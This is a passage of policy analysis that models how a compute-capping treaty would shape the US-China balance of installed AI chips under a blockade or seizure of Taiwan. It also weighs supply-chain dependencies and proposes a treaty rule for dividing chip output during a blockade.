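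Such small amounts would matter much more under a cap. In the example, China needs only 5 new units a year to stay at its limit, and Huawei's 2026 output would be enough. If the United States got no new chips, it would lose 15 units a year to wear and fall from 75 to 45 after two years. The ratio of American to Chinese units would drop from 3 to 1.8. If Huawei made 1.5 units a year instead, China would fall to 18 units and the ratio would be 2.5. The American lead shrinks in both cases, even though China's economy would suffer more.

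The United States could largely protect itself by producing those 15 replacement units outside Taiwan. They equal 2.25 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output. The chips would also have to be packaged outside Taiwan, and memory would have to keep arriving from South Korea. Those shipments would be doubtful in a war that, according to Insurance Journal, would cost South Korea 23% of its GDP.

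Without a cap, the United States would lose much more compute in a blockade. If its 75 units grew 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's total recently did, it would have 195. A year-long blockade would leave it with 60 instead, a loss of 135 units compared with 15 under the cap. A cap would therefore reduce how much Beijing could damage the American position in AI by cutting off Taiwan. It would probably have little effect on the risk of war, though, because Beijing wanted control of Taiwan long before AI chips became important.

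A seizure would also give China finished chips. One month of Nvidia's 2026 output is almost 13 units, more than half of China's limit in the example. If the treaty held world output to 26 units a year, a month's production would be only about 2 units. The factories might be worth much less to China than they appear, because they depend on Dutch lithography machines, American software and Japanese silicon wafers. Japan supplies about 90% of the world's wafers, according to the Observer Research Foundation.

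A compute treaty would probably not survive an invasion, but it might survive a short blockade. The parties would then need a rule for dividing the chips still being made elsewhere. A fixed 3:1 split would oblige the United States to let China have a quarter of them while Chinese ships were blocking Taiwan's exports, and no American government would do that. The drafters could suspend the sharing rule whenever world output fell by more than half, while keeping the limits on installed chips. The United States could then rebuild to 75 units, and China would still have to stay within 25.
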